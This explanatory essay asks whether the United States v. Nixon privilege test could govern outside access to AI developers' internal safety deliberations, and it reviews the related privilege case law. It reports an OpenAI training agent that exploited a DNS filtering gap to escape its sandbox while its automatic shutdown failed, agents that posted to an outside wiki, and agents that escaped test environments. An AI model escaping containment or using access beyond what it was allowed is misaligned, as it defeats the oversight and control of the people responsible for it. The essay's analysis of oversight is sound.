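# Can the United States v. Nixon privilege test govern outside access to AI developers' internal safety deliberations?

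## What are an AI developer's safety deliberations, and why would an outsider need to see them?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before such a company trains a new model further, or lets staff or customers use it, people inside the company argue about whether that is safe enough. The company's safety deliberations are the memos, chat messages, minutes and unfinished drafts that record this argument. Outsiders rarely see them, and the law on when they should is unsettled. One possible rule is the test from *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 case in which the US Supreme Court decided when a President must hand over his confidential conversations.

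### The decisions

Much of the internal debate concerns danger thresholds, which are levels of ability that a company names in advance, promising extra safeguards for any model that reaches them. By August 2025, nine developers had thresholds in their safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical.

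Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical ability in cyberattack, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did have that ability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In the 25 days between the two determinations, the company gathered more evidence, and someone had to judge what it showed.

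Another such decision is whether to release a model. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Developers also decide when to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

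The *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. An outsider who sees only the final decision may never learn that leadership rejected its own experts' recommendation.

### Four kinds of record

The records of a decision like the one on Astra fall into four kinds. All the examples in the right-hand column are invented except the September 1 designation.

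| Kind of record | What it holds | What it might look like for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, logs, findings from staged attacks | How many hacking tasks the model finished |
| Deliberation | Memos, messages, minutes and drafts in which staff argue | A memo arguing that the scores understate the danger |
| Final decisions with reasons | What the company decided, and its stated grounds | The September 1 designation and the case for it |
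| Legal advice | Lawyers' confidential counsel to the company | An opinion on which authorities the company must notify |

Real files can be harder to sort. If an engineer pastes a log into a chat and adds that she doesn't believe the number, her message contains both a test result and deliberation. A safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough) is deliberation while staff are still debating the draft, but becomes a final decision with reasons once the company adopts it. There will be more of these documents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

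Outside access to deliberations is harder to settle than access to legal advice or test results. Attorney-client privilege already protects legal advice, though it doesn't cover an engineering memo just because somebody copied in a lawyer. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep a test score secret, but protecting frank discussion isn't one of them, because the score is the same whoever reads it.

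### A pause, and what the accounts of it leave out

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, was doing a search task as part of its training. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot.

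OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume after confirming the fix and running more staged attacks on the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, after OpenAI had added blocks at two independent layers, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

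OpenAI volunteered most of this detail, but less of it soon appeared in a later account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, revisits the pause. In EconoTimes' summary of that post, monitors detected a model exploiting a configuration error, and OpenAI paused and closed the gap. The summary omits the failed shutdown. OpenAI had disclosed it in September, so this isn't concealment, but anyone who read only the summary would assume that the alarm system had worked as designed.

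EconoTimes and 日本時事新聞 both give September 20 as the start of the pause, but a single date leaves out the time between two steps. In the incident report that IANS quoted, OpenAI said it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else. It announced the wider pause late that week. The gap between the two steps might have been an hour or several days, and during it people at OpenAI would have argued about whether one leaky run justified halting all the others.

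The run continued for two and a half hours after the September alert. In August OpenAI had said that the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert had that rating, the run continued for about two hours past the limit. Perhaps the staff on call believed that the automatic shutdown had worked. They might have spent the time arguing over whether the alarm was real, or somebody might have wanted to save an expensive run. The timestamps in the log would be the same in each case, but the messages that staff sent each other that day could probably show which of these guesses is right.

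A developer may also publish nothing about an event. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI has since let any employee propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Those disagreements will also leave records, presumably even when they end in a decision not to publish.

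### What the deliberation adds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for outside access in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld its negative findings. They want auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews, and to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave, because risk comes from the organization as well as the model and can arise even from a model that is never released.

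A finding can be softened as a report is revised. For example, a tester might write that a safeguard fails under a certain attack, and two drafts later the report might say that the safeguard "may have limitations in some settings". Each edit might be defensible, and the test result still exists, but only the drafts show who changed the sentence and why. Similarly, a final decision gives the reasons that prevailed, so an outsider may need the earlier deliberations to learn of an objection that was overruled.

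Deadlines are harder to see from outside. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is a fair description of the effects of caution, and those effects put pressure on anyone who has to ask for more of it. This doesn't show that pressure has changed a decision at OpenAI, which chose to stop in the cases above, but it suggests that an auditor would want to look for such pressure.

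Past deliberations are about the best guide to whether this company will stop the next run in time when stopping is expensive and the evidence is ambiguous, because that depends on how its people handle doubt. Auditors can't learn this from tests, which they can rerun only on the system that exists today. There is still a decent argument that auditors should leave the memos alone and do their own testing. An auditor who wants to know whether the DNS gap is closed will learn more from an afternoon of trying to get through it than from a year of reading staff chat. Deliberations can also mislead, since dissent takes little effort, some of it is ill-informed, and people write differently when they expect to be read.

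### Who is asking

Here, an auditor is an independent private body that checks a developer's safety claims, normally under contract. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information. Both may want the same memo, but the developer's refusal to provide it has different consequences for each.

If a developer refuses an auditor access, the auditor can usually only complain or walk away. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who do grant access mostly use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began with four outside groups in November 2026. The groups' access looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according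 to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

A developer that turns a regulator down needs a legal ground, and a judge can decide whether the ground is any good.

### Why a developer would refuse

The reason for confidentiality closest to *Nixon* is candor. People who expect outsiders to read their doubts may stop writing them down, which would probably make the company less safe. This worry is reasonable, but employees may also keep quiet because they fear their employer. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also claimed that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI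 safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI defended the firings.

Litigation is a more concrete fear. On the day OpenAI published its November account, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. A memo saying "we should have stopped sooner" would help California's case. Memos that urge caution also carry a risk. TechSpot reported that a call by the head of Anthropic to slow development, which Altman backed, had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Given these two cases, a company lawyer might well advise staff to write down as little as possible.

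Trade secrets and security are simpler concerns. An argument about whether a training run is safe will often describe how the run works, which competitors would want to know. An argument about a containment failure describes the vulnerability, possibly before anyone has fixed it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential, and propose that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive ones on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This protects fairly well against leaks to rivals and attackers, but it does much less to address concerns about candor or litigation, where the company may fear the auditor's conclusions as much as any leak.

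### Some legal vocabulary

A **subpoena** is a formal demand to testify or hand over documents, and a court can punish refusal. Courts and many government agencies can issue subpoenas, but agencies usually have to ask a court to enforce them.

A **privilege** is a legal right to withhold evidence that its holder would otherwise have to produce. It is stronger than confidentiality. A company can keep a confidential salary list from the public but still have to give it to a court, because the list isn't privileged. A strong enough reason for disclosure can override a **qualified privilege**, but not an absolute one.

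A **presumption** is an assumption that a court keeps until someone gives it enough reason to drop it. A presumptively privileged document stays protected until the party seeking it shows why the holder should produce it. **In camera review** is a judge's private inspection of the disputed material to decide what, if anything, to release.

Suppose a regulator subpoenaed the messages that OpenAI staff exchanged on September 20, and the law gave the company a qualified privilege over them, which is doubtful. OpenAI would claim the privilege, and the messages would be presumed protected. The regulator would then have to explain what it needed from them that it couldn't get from the logs. If the explanation was good enough, a judge would read the messages in private and give the regulator the relevant parts. The company would keep the rest, including jokes, trade secrets and tentative concerns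 about other matters.

An auditor has no subpoena, so it could not start this process, and the developer would have no demand to assert a privilege against. A contract or a new statute would have to create any similar procedure.

### The puzzle

The sequence in that example is roughly the one in *Nixon*, where the Court treated the President's conversations as presumptively privileged but held that the privilege must yield to a demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. This test is appealing for AI oversight because it protects candor without letting the speaker decide what stays secret, and courts have half a century of practice with it. But the Court designed it for a branch of government and based the privilege on the President's place in the Constitution. OpenAI has no such place, and an auditor is not seeking evidence for a criminal trial. No published proposal appears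 to apply *Nixon* to audits of AI developers, so the comparison has to start from the cases themselves.

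## What did United States v. Nixon decide, and what is a "sufficient showing"?

On June 17, 1972, police arrested several men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters at the Watergate building in Washington. The burglars had connections to President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. Within a year, the White House was under investigation by a Senate committee and by a Special Prosecutor, whom the Attorney General had appointed to act independently of the President. In July 1973 a former aide told the senators that Nixon had been recording his conversations, and both the committee and the prosecutor demanded tapes.

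Archibald Cox, the first Special Prosecutor, subpoenaed nine tapes for a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges. He won most of what he wanted from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, in *Nixon v. Sirica* (1973). Nixon then had him fired. According to Garvey's 2022 Congressional Research Service report, *Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications*, the outcry forced the President to comply with the ruling and accept a new Special Prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

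On March 1, 1974, the grand jury indicted seven men who had worked in the White House or for the re-election committee. The charges included conspiracy to obstruct justice. The grand jury also named Nixon as a co-conspirator but did not charge him. Jaworski subpoenaed more tapes, this time as evidence for the trial. Nixon published edited transcripts of 43 conversations but refused to hand over the recordings, claiming privilege.

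Nixon lost in the Supreme Court in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the opinion for all eight justices who took part, and the Court issued it 16 days after hearing the arguments. Nixon resigned on August 9.

Nixon's lawyers first argued that no court could review his claim, because only the President could decide which of his conversations to withhold. Burger answered that courts decide what the law is, including how far a President's privilege reaches. The lawyers also argued that even if a court could review the privilege, it should defeat this subpoena. Burger's answer to that second argument is the test that might carry over to AI developers.

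### The ordinary rule for subpoenas

Burger first checked whether the subpoena was valid, because if it wasn't, the Court wouldn't need to decide the privilege claim. Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge cancel a demand for documents if complying would be "unreasonable or oppressive". Courts had mostly applied the rule using a four-part test from a 1952 trial-court case. Under that test, a party who wants documents before trial must show that they are relevant evidence, that it can't reasonably get them elsewhere in time, that it can't prepare properly without them, and that it isn't on a "fishing expedition". Burger reduced this test to three requirements: relevancy, admissibility and specificity.

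Relevancy was hard to show because Jaworski had not heard the tapes. For many, he had sworn testimony or statements from a participant in the conversation. For the others, he could say only who had met, when and where. The Supreme Court accepted that these facts, in context, made it reasonable to infer that at least part of each conversation concerned the alleged crimes.

The obvious objection to admitting the tapes was the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made outside court. But prosecutors can use a defendant's own words against him, and sometimes against his fellow conspirators. At least one defendant apparently spoke on most of the tapes.

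Specificity was the easiest requirement for Jaworski to meet, because the White House had already given him its daily logs and appointment records, which he could use to list the meetings one by one. A regulator could likewise use the monitoring log of OpenAI's September 20 run to request only what the on-call staff wrote between the alert and the manual shutdown.

Burger concluded that the Special Prosecutor had made "a sufficient showing to justify a subpoena for production before trial" and added that the tapes were not available from any other source. He reached both conclusions before considering the President's privilege. Someone with no privilege to claim would have had to hand over the tapes on that showing.

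### What happens once the President claims privilege

A President who thinks complying would harm the public interest may claim privilege. The trial judge must then presume that the material is privileged and require the prosecutor to show that it is "essential to the justice" of the pending criminal case. If the prosecutor fails, the inquiry ends and not even the judge hears the tapes. Burger took the phrase "essential to the justice" from Chief Justice John Marshall, who presided over the prosecutions of Aaron Burr in 1807 and faced a similar dispute over letters to President Jefferson.

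If the prosecutor succeeds, the judge listens to the tapes in private. The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to send the tapes to the trial judge, John Sirica, and left the sorting to him. Sirica had to pick out the statements that were relevant and admissible and cut everything else. The cut material became privileged again, and he had to return it under seal. He could not reveal anything to anyone until he released it to the prosecutor, though he could privately ask the lawyers on both sides for help with a disputed cut.

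The D.C. Circuit had described this sorting process in more detail the year before. It told Nixon to divide the recordings into segments, index them, and specify which segment each claim of privilege covered. He could hold back passages on national defense or foreign relations and ask Sirica to reconsider whether he needed to hear them. Sirica would listen to everything else in dispute, then either uphold the claim or release all or part of the item. If relevant and irrelevant talk could not be separated, he could write a statement for the grand jury of whatever bore on possible crimes.

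The court compared a judge who did this to a bystander who overhears a conversation and later testifies about the relevant part. The grand jury would learn what a participant had said about Watergate without hearing the rude language he had used. For a safety memo at an AI developer, the equivalent might be a judge's note that an engineer had objected to a release and why, leaving out her opinion of her manager. This approach somewhat weakens the argument that candid records can't be shared without exposing the candid remarks in them.

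### Two showings, one phrase

Burger took less than a sentence to address what a prosecutor must show to overcome the presumption of privilege. He wrote that Jaworski had persuaded Sirica with "a sufficient showing", and that nothing in the record allowed the justices to say Sirica was wrong.

Burger used the phrase "sufficient showing" for both the ordinary subpoena rule, Rule 17(c), on page 702 of the official report, and the privilege, on pages 713 and 714. The showing for the privilege has to be harder, or at least different, since a prosecutor who has satisfied Rule 17(c) must still make it. But the Supreme Court never said how much harder, or identified what in the record, much of which was under seal, had been sufficient.

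The rest of the opinion doesn't settle what showing is sufficient. In one place the evidence must be "essential". In another, Burger worried about losing evidence that is "demonstrably relevant". In a third, he accepted conversations that have "some bearing" on the case, a much weaker standard. Lawyers usually quote the line that a general claim of privilege must yield to "the demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a pending criminal trial", which is compatible with any of these standards.

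Lawyers soon disagreed about what counted as a sufficient showing. Cox, who had lost his job over the earlier tapes, thought the critical test was probably just relevance and admissibility, which would merely repeat Rule 17(c). Paul Freund, writing in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1974, thought the Court wanted a stronger showing than relevance. In 1990 Judge Laurence Silberman mostly agreed with Cox. He found no requirement in the opinion beyond the Rule 17(c) showing, although he allowed in a footnote that the evidence might also have to be available only from the President.

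### The answer in *In re Sealed Case*

The D.C. Circuit took up the disagreement in *In re Sealed Case* (1997). Judge Patricia Wald thought it would be "strange indeed" if overcoming the privilege required nothing more than Rule 17(c) does, because the privilege would then have no practical benefit. That is slightly too strong, since a judge would still protect the President by reviewing the material first and returning whatever was irrelevant. Her better argument was that Burger turned to the privilege only after finding that the subpoena satisfied the rule, which would be odd if the two questions were the same.

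She also rejected the opposite extreme. Burger had stressed again and again how much a criminal court needs relevant evidence, so he can't have meant that a prosecutor must prove the material critical to an accurate verdict. Wald settled on two requirements:

1. Each distinct group of the subpoenaed materials likely contains important evidence, meaning evidence directly relevant to issues that the parties expect to be central to the trial.
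2. That evidence is not available elsewhere with due diligence.

Under the second requirement, the party seeking privileged material must first look elsewhere and be ready to describe where it looked and why it still needs the material.

These two requirements do not add much at a criminal trial. Wald conceded that the first would have limited impact there, because Rule 17(c) already keeps out irrelevant and speculative demands. The second looks much like part of the 1952 test, and Burger had already found, while applying Rule 17(c), that the tapes were unavailable elsewhere. The requirements do add that the evidence must bear on a central issue and that the prosecutor must account more carefully for efforts to find it elsewhere.

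The difference is large for a grand jury. Under a 1991 Supreme Court decision, judges must presume that a grand jury's subpoena is reasonable. If someone challenges its relevance, the judge must enforce it unless there is no reasonable possibility that it will turn up anything relevant to the investigation. To overcome a claim of presidential privilege, the same grand jury has to show that the evidence is important and unavailable elsewhere. The privilege therefore raises the burden most for those who would otherwise have to show the least. A regulator's investigative demand is probably closer to a grand jury's subpoena than to a trial prosecutor's, so giving AI developers a *Nixon*-style privilege would change more for regulators than the original case suggests.

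### The test applied to 84 documents

*In re Sealed Case* is also one of the few cases that show the test applied to ordinary office documents. In 1994 an Independent Counsel, a later version of the Special Prosecutor, was investigating whether Mike Espy, the Secretary of Agriculture, had illegally accepted gifts. The White House Counsel had looked into the same allegations for President Clinton and published a report. Three days after the report came out, the grand jury subpoenaed the papers behind it. The White House handed over several folders and withheld 84 documents, mostly drafts, outlines of questions to pursue, and notes of meetings and calls.

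These are much closer to an AI developer's safety deliberations than Nixon's tapes are. They record people working out what had happened and what to say about it, and nobody suspected the writers of a crime.

The Independent Counsel made two arguments for getting the White House papers. The first was that the White House had investigated the same conduct as the grand jury, so its files were bound to be relevant. Wald agreed that they probably were, but ruled that this was not enough. The White House had told the Independent Counsel that the papers included notes of interviews with two lawyers at the Agriculture Department, but he had not said whether he had interviewed lawyers there himself. He had also suggested that the papers might contain statements from witnesses who had since stopped cooperating, without giving any reason to think so. And he had issued the subpoena three days after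 the report, five weeks into his own investigation, so it did not look like a last resort.

The second, narrower argument succeeded, but the public version of the opinion omits the argument itself to protect the grand jury's secrecy.

Wald acknowledged an unfairness here, since it is hard to prove that you can't get information elsewhere when you don't know what the information is. The White House had made this harder with an "extremely sketchy" list of what it was withholding. She softened the problem in two ways. If a grand jury tries other sources and gets nowhere, that failure goes far toward proving need. And once the grand jury has shown enough for the judge to review the withheld material, the standard drops sharply, and the judge should release anything that might reasonably be relevant to the need it described.

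She also told the trial judge not to release the purely deliberative parts of the White House lawyers' papers, because the grand jury was investigating Espy, not the lawyers. The grand jury could have the facts the lawyers had collected, but it had no use for their arguments about them. By the same reasoning, an investigator who wants to know what an AI model did would get only the facts in a safety memo, while one asking whether managers ignored a warning would have a claim to the arguments as well.

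Both successful tapes cases also depended on luck. In *Nixon v. Sirica* the D.C. Circuit said that the strength of the prosecutor's showing came from events "unlikely soon, if ever, to recur". Nixon had publicly let his aides testify about possible crimes, and before the Senate committee they contradicted one another about what people had said in particular meetings. The contradictions raised the possibility of perjury and showed which recordings could prove it. Without that testimony Cox would have been in much the same position as the Independent Counsel in 1994, because a need-based test favors an outsider who already knows quite a lot.

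### Why the conversations had any protection

Nixon's lawyers had offered two grounds for absolute secrecy. The first, which Burger called "common to all governments," was that officials need to talk in confidence with their advisers. People who expect the public to hear their remarks, he wrote, may well hold back out of concern for appearances and their own interests, and decisions suffer. He thought this too plain to need much discussion and supported it with "human experience" and a footnote about the Constitutional Convention of 1787, whose members met in private and whose records stayed sealed for more than 30 years.

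The second ground was specific to the American separation of powers. The President's counsel argued that because the executive branch is independent within its own sphere, a court cannot force the President to produce evidence for a criminal trial.

The Supreme Court held that neither the need for candor nor the separation of powers could support an absolute privilege, but that each supported a weaker one. Presidential communications are presumed privileged because the public has an interest in Presidents hearing blunt advice. The separation of powers gives the privilege constitutional status, even though the Constitution never mentions it. Because of that status, Wald explained, courts look harder at attempts to override this privilege than at attempts to override the deliberative process privilege, the mainly common-law protection for advice inside government agencies.

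An engineer at OpenAI could make the candor argument almost word for word, but not the argument from the President's constitutional role. *Nixon* leaves unclear whether candor would have been enough by itself, since Burger never had to consider it apart from that role. He did warn that courts do not create privileges lightly or read them broadly, because every privilege gets in the way of finding the truth.

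Burger also limited the balancing test in *Nixon* to the general interest in confidentiality, so specific, dangerous secrets get different treatment. Nixon had claimed only that presidential conversations in general should stay confidential, not that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets. The Court would have shown him far more deference if he had made the second claim. In an earlier case about military secrets, it had said that a judge who is satisfied that disclosure would be dangerous should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in chambers.

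### Why Burger doubted a chill

Burger accepted that exposure makes advisers less frank, but he did not believe that this subpoena would do so. He wrote that "the infrequent occasions of disclosure" in criminal prosecutions would not lead advisers to temper their remarks. He borrowed the point from a 1933 opinion about juries, in which Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a juror of ordinary firmness will speak his mind even though a court might, on rare occasions, inquire into what he said. Cardozo acknowledged that an occasional "timid soul" might not, but he thought that possibility too remote to shape the law.

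The apparent conflict between the two passages disappears if people are silenced by a real expectation of publicity rather than by a small chance that a court will one day want a few of their conversations. Whether people hold back then depends on how often disclosure happens. Wald wrote in 1997 that the risk of a chill grows with the likelihood of disclosure, and that grand juries, because they inquire so broadly, could threaten presidential confidentiality much more often than trials do. This was one of her reasons for holding grand juries to the strict standard.

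Burger's argument was about rare disclosures, and audits are meant to be routine, so a developer whose auditors read its internal safety discussions every quarter can take no reassurance from it. He cited no study for or against a chilling effect. Whether regular reading by outsiders changes what people write is a factual question that we cannot settle from his opinion.

### When Congress asks

In footnote 19, the Supreme Court limited its decision to the conflict between a general interest in confidentiality and the need for evidence in a criminal trial. It did not decide what should happen when the evidence is for a civil lawsuit, when Congress makes the demand, or when the President is protecting state secrets. Other cases have answered some of these questions, and in them the need that a requester must show depends on the requester's role.

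The Senate committee that first heard about the tapes subpoenaed recordings of five conversations between Nixon and his former counsel, John Dean, but never got them through the courts. Two months before the Supreme Court ruled for Jaworski, Chief Judge David Bazelon (1974) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities v. Nixon* that the committee had not shown enough need. The committee had to show that the tapes were "demonstrably critical to the responsible fulfillment of the Committee's functions".

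The committee had argued that there was already evidence of crimes by the President and his closest associates, and that this alone should defeat the privilege. Bazelon disagreed. The test depended on the function for which the committee wanted the material and how necessary the material was to that function, not on how badly the President might have behaved. This rule is surprising because it means that strong suspicion of wrongdoing isn't enough to obtain the material, and that a requester with the right function doesn't have to accuse anybody.

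Bazelon then considered the committee's two functions. The first was to oversee the executive branch and expose misconduct. But the House Judiciary Committee, which was considering impeachment, already had copies of all five tapes, so the senators' need was "merely cumulative". The second was to write laws, and here he compared the committee with a grand jury. Legislators mostly consider what a new law would do and whether people would accept it, and they often legislate on conflicting accounts of the past. A grand jury has to decide whether a named person probably committed a specific crime, and if that crime is lying about a conversation, it needs the exact words.

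By then Nixon had also published partial transcripts. The committee replied that it needed the tapes to check the transcripts, recover deleted and inaudible passages, and hear the tone of voice. Bazelon objected that the committee could not name a single legislative decision that depended on these things, though they were reasonable for an investigator to want.

The comparison is useful for AI regulation because one agency may do both kinds of work. A regulator drafting a general rule on when developers must pause training resembles the committee, and could probably manage with test results and published incident reports. If the same regulator is deciding whether a company lied to it about why a particular training run continued, it resembles the grand jury and may need the messages themselves.

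Relying too heavily on this one case would be a mistake. Garvey points out that it rested on two unusual facts: the House committee held copies, and transcripts had been published. As of May 2022, it was the only appeals court decision on the merits of a sitting President's privilege claim against a congressional investigation, and the Supreme Court had never decided such a claim. Congress and Presidents usually negotiate these disputes.

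### When private parties sue

Civil lawsuits can overcome the privilege too. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit decided *Dellums v. Powell*, a class action over arrests at the 1971 "May Day" protests against the Vietnam War. The plaintiffs wanted White House tapes and transcripts of conversations between Nixon and the officials they were suing. By Garvey's account, the court rejected the argument that the privilege is absolute in civil cases and found the plaintiffs' need strong enough because they were trying to vindicate constitutional rights, had no comparable source, and had enough evidence for their claims to show they weren't simply harassing a former President. The court also temporarily barred them from sharing the material. It stressed that Nixon had left office and that no sitting President supported his claim.

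A sitting administration did much better in the Supreme Court's *Cheney v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia* (2004). President George W. Bush had set up a group of officials, led by Vice President Dick Cheney, to advise him on energy policy. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club claimed that private lobbyists had participated so fully in the group's meetings that they were effectively members. If so, a federal law on advisory committees would require the group to open its records. The trial judge let the two organizations use discovery, the pretrial process for demanding information from an opponent, to find out.

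The D.C. Circuit admitted that the requests were very broad, but read *Nixon* as requiring Cheney to go through them and claim privilege in detail before he could raise any larger constitutional objection. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, said that this misread *Nixon*. Jaworski had asked for precisely identified recordings for a criminal trial, and withholding them would have kept a court from doing its essential work. The plaintiffs against Cheney had asked for far more, in a civil suit, to learn whether the disclosure law applied to the group at all. Civil cases also have weaker filters against flimsy claims than criminal prosecutions do. The lower courts could themselves have narrowed the requests before making the Vice President say what was privileged.

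Kennedy did not rule on executive privilege, because the administration had avoided claiming it. He sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider. Even so, Dorf on Law's *Does it Matter Who Challenges Executive Privilege?* (2007) found that Kennedy's opinion drew a "fairly sharp distinction" between criminal and civil proceedings. I would give equal weight to the breadth of the requests.

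Whoever wants the records must therefore narrow the demand before the other side has to defend each document.

### When the readers keep quiet

Another case did not involve a subpoena or a trial. After Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that put his presidential materials, an estimated 42 million pages and 880 tape recordings, in the custody of a government agency. Professional archivists would screen them, return purely personal items to him, and prepare the rest for lawful government use and eventual public access. Nixon argued that the screening alone would violate the privilege, because future advisers would hold back if they knew archivists might read their words.

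In 1977 the Supreme Court rejected this in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*. The justices agreed that the privilege outlasts a President's term, since it exists for the country's benefit rather than the President's. But they gave Nixon's claim less weight because neither of his successors supported it, and they noted that he could claim privilege over at most 200,000 of the items. They called the screening "a very limited intrusion". Archivists had done the same work for earlier presidential libraries, and the law let Nixon raise his privileges before anything became public. Given those safeguards, the Court held, the privilege had to yield to Congress's purposes of preserving the materials and keeping them available for lawful governmental and historical use.

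The archivists could read the pages without anyone showing a specific need for each one. In the tapes case, the prosecutor, Jaworski, had to justify each recording before even a judge could listen. The requirements seem to have differed because Jaworski wanted to play the tapes at a trial, while the archivists were only sorting the material and had to keep it confidential.

Justice William Rehnquist warned in his dissent in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* that the decision would let any future Congress seize a departing President's papers, and that this was a real threat to candid advice.

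Of all these cases, this one is closest to the situation of an auditor who reads a developer's files under a strict duty of confidentiality, and it suggests that such reading might need less justification than disclosure in court. The comparison is imperfect because the archivists worked for the executive branch, whose secrets these were, and the Supreme Court said that screening by Congress or an outside agency would have been more intrusive. A company's internal review team is in the archivists' position, but an independent auditor is an outsider who, unlike an archivist, reads the files to judge the people who wrote them.

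## How does the common-law deliberative process privilege differ from the President's?

Chief Justice Burger based the protection for Nixon's conversations on the need for candid advice and on the President's place in the Constitution. Most federal officials can claim only the need for candid advice. Courts protect their memos under the deliberative process privilege, which judges developed case by case. Government lawyers invoke it far more often than the presidential communications privilege, and it covers many more people but gives each of them less protection.

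### Two cases in footnote 17

After the Second World War, the US government sold surplus aluminum plants. Kaiser Aluminum later sued over the terms of its purchase and asked for a memo in which an official's assistant advised on such sales. In 1958 Stanley Reed, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on the Court of Claims, refused to order the government to produce it. He reasoned that staff would comment less freely if publicity made them take the blame for errors that were properly the responsibility of the official with the power to decide.

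The deliberative process privilege covers "advisory opinions, recommendations and deliberations" that go into making government decisions and policies. Spottswood Robinson, a federal trial judge in Washington, gave this definition in a 1966 case over a demand for Justice Department papers, which arose from a dispute between the East and West German successors to the Carl Zeiss optics company. He largely sided with the department. Courts still quote his definition, as Judge Wald did in *In re Sealed Case*.

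Burger cited both cases in footnote 17 of *Nixon* to support the President's privilege, although neither involved a President. One was about surplus factories and the other about a brand of lenses. His argument about candor, which drew partly on these cases, applies about as well to a junior civil servant as to a White House chief of staff.

### Predecisional and deliberative

To qualify for the deliberative process privilege, a document must be predecisional, meaning that it was written before the agency decided the matter. A memo that only explains a decision already made does not qualify. The document must also be deliberative, meaning that it was part of weighing the options. This excludes an email that books a meeting room, even if it was sent before the decision.

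The Supreme Court has explained these requirements mainly in cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold internal memos that an opponent in a lawsuit couldn't normally get, and courts read it as including the privileges that apply in lawsuits. Because a requester's particular need for a document doesn't matter under FOIA, these cases help show what the privilege covers but not when it can be overcome.

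In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the retailer Sears, Roebuck wanted memos from the National Labor Relations Board, whose General Counsel decides whether to file a complaint when someone accuses an employer or union of breaking labor law. According to Ballotpedia's *National Labor Relations Board v. Sears, Roebuck & Co*, the justices ruled that the agency could withhold memos explaining why the General Counsel had filed a complaint, but not memos explaining why he hadn't.

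The procedure explains this result. A refusal to file ends the case, so the memo behind it states the agency's final position and works as a kind of law for the people involved. Sears had argued that FOIA exists to prevent "secret law". A decision to file starts a case that the Board will decide later, and the memo behind it is the work of lawyers still preparing their side. The Court added that a memo loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it as its reasoning.

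For an AI developer, the same distinction would protect the arguments leading up to a release but not the stated reasons for it.

*Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) tested whether the deliberative process privilege covers drafts that never became final. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on the structures that draw cooling water into power plants and factories, and two wildlife agencies had to assess its danger to protected species. Their staff drafted opinions that the rule was likely to jeopardize some species. The EPA then changed the rule, and the agencies concluded that the new version was safe enough. When the Sierra Club asked for the drafts, an appeals court ordered their release because they represented the agencies' final view of the earlier proposal, even though they were labeled drafts, according to ELR's *United States Fish and Wildlife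 Service v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021).

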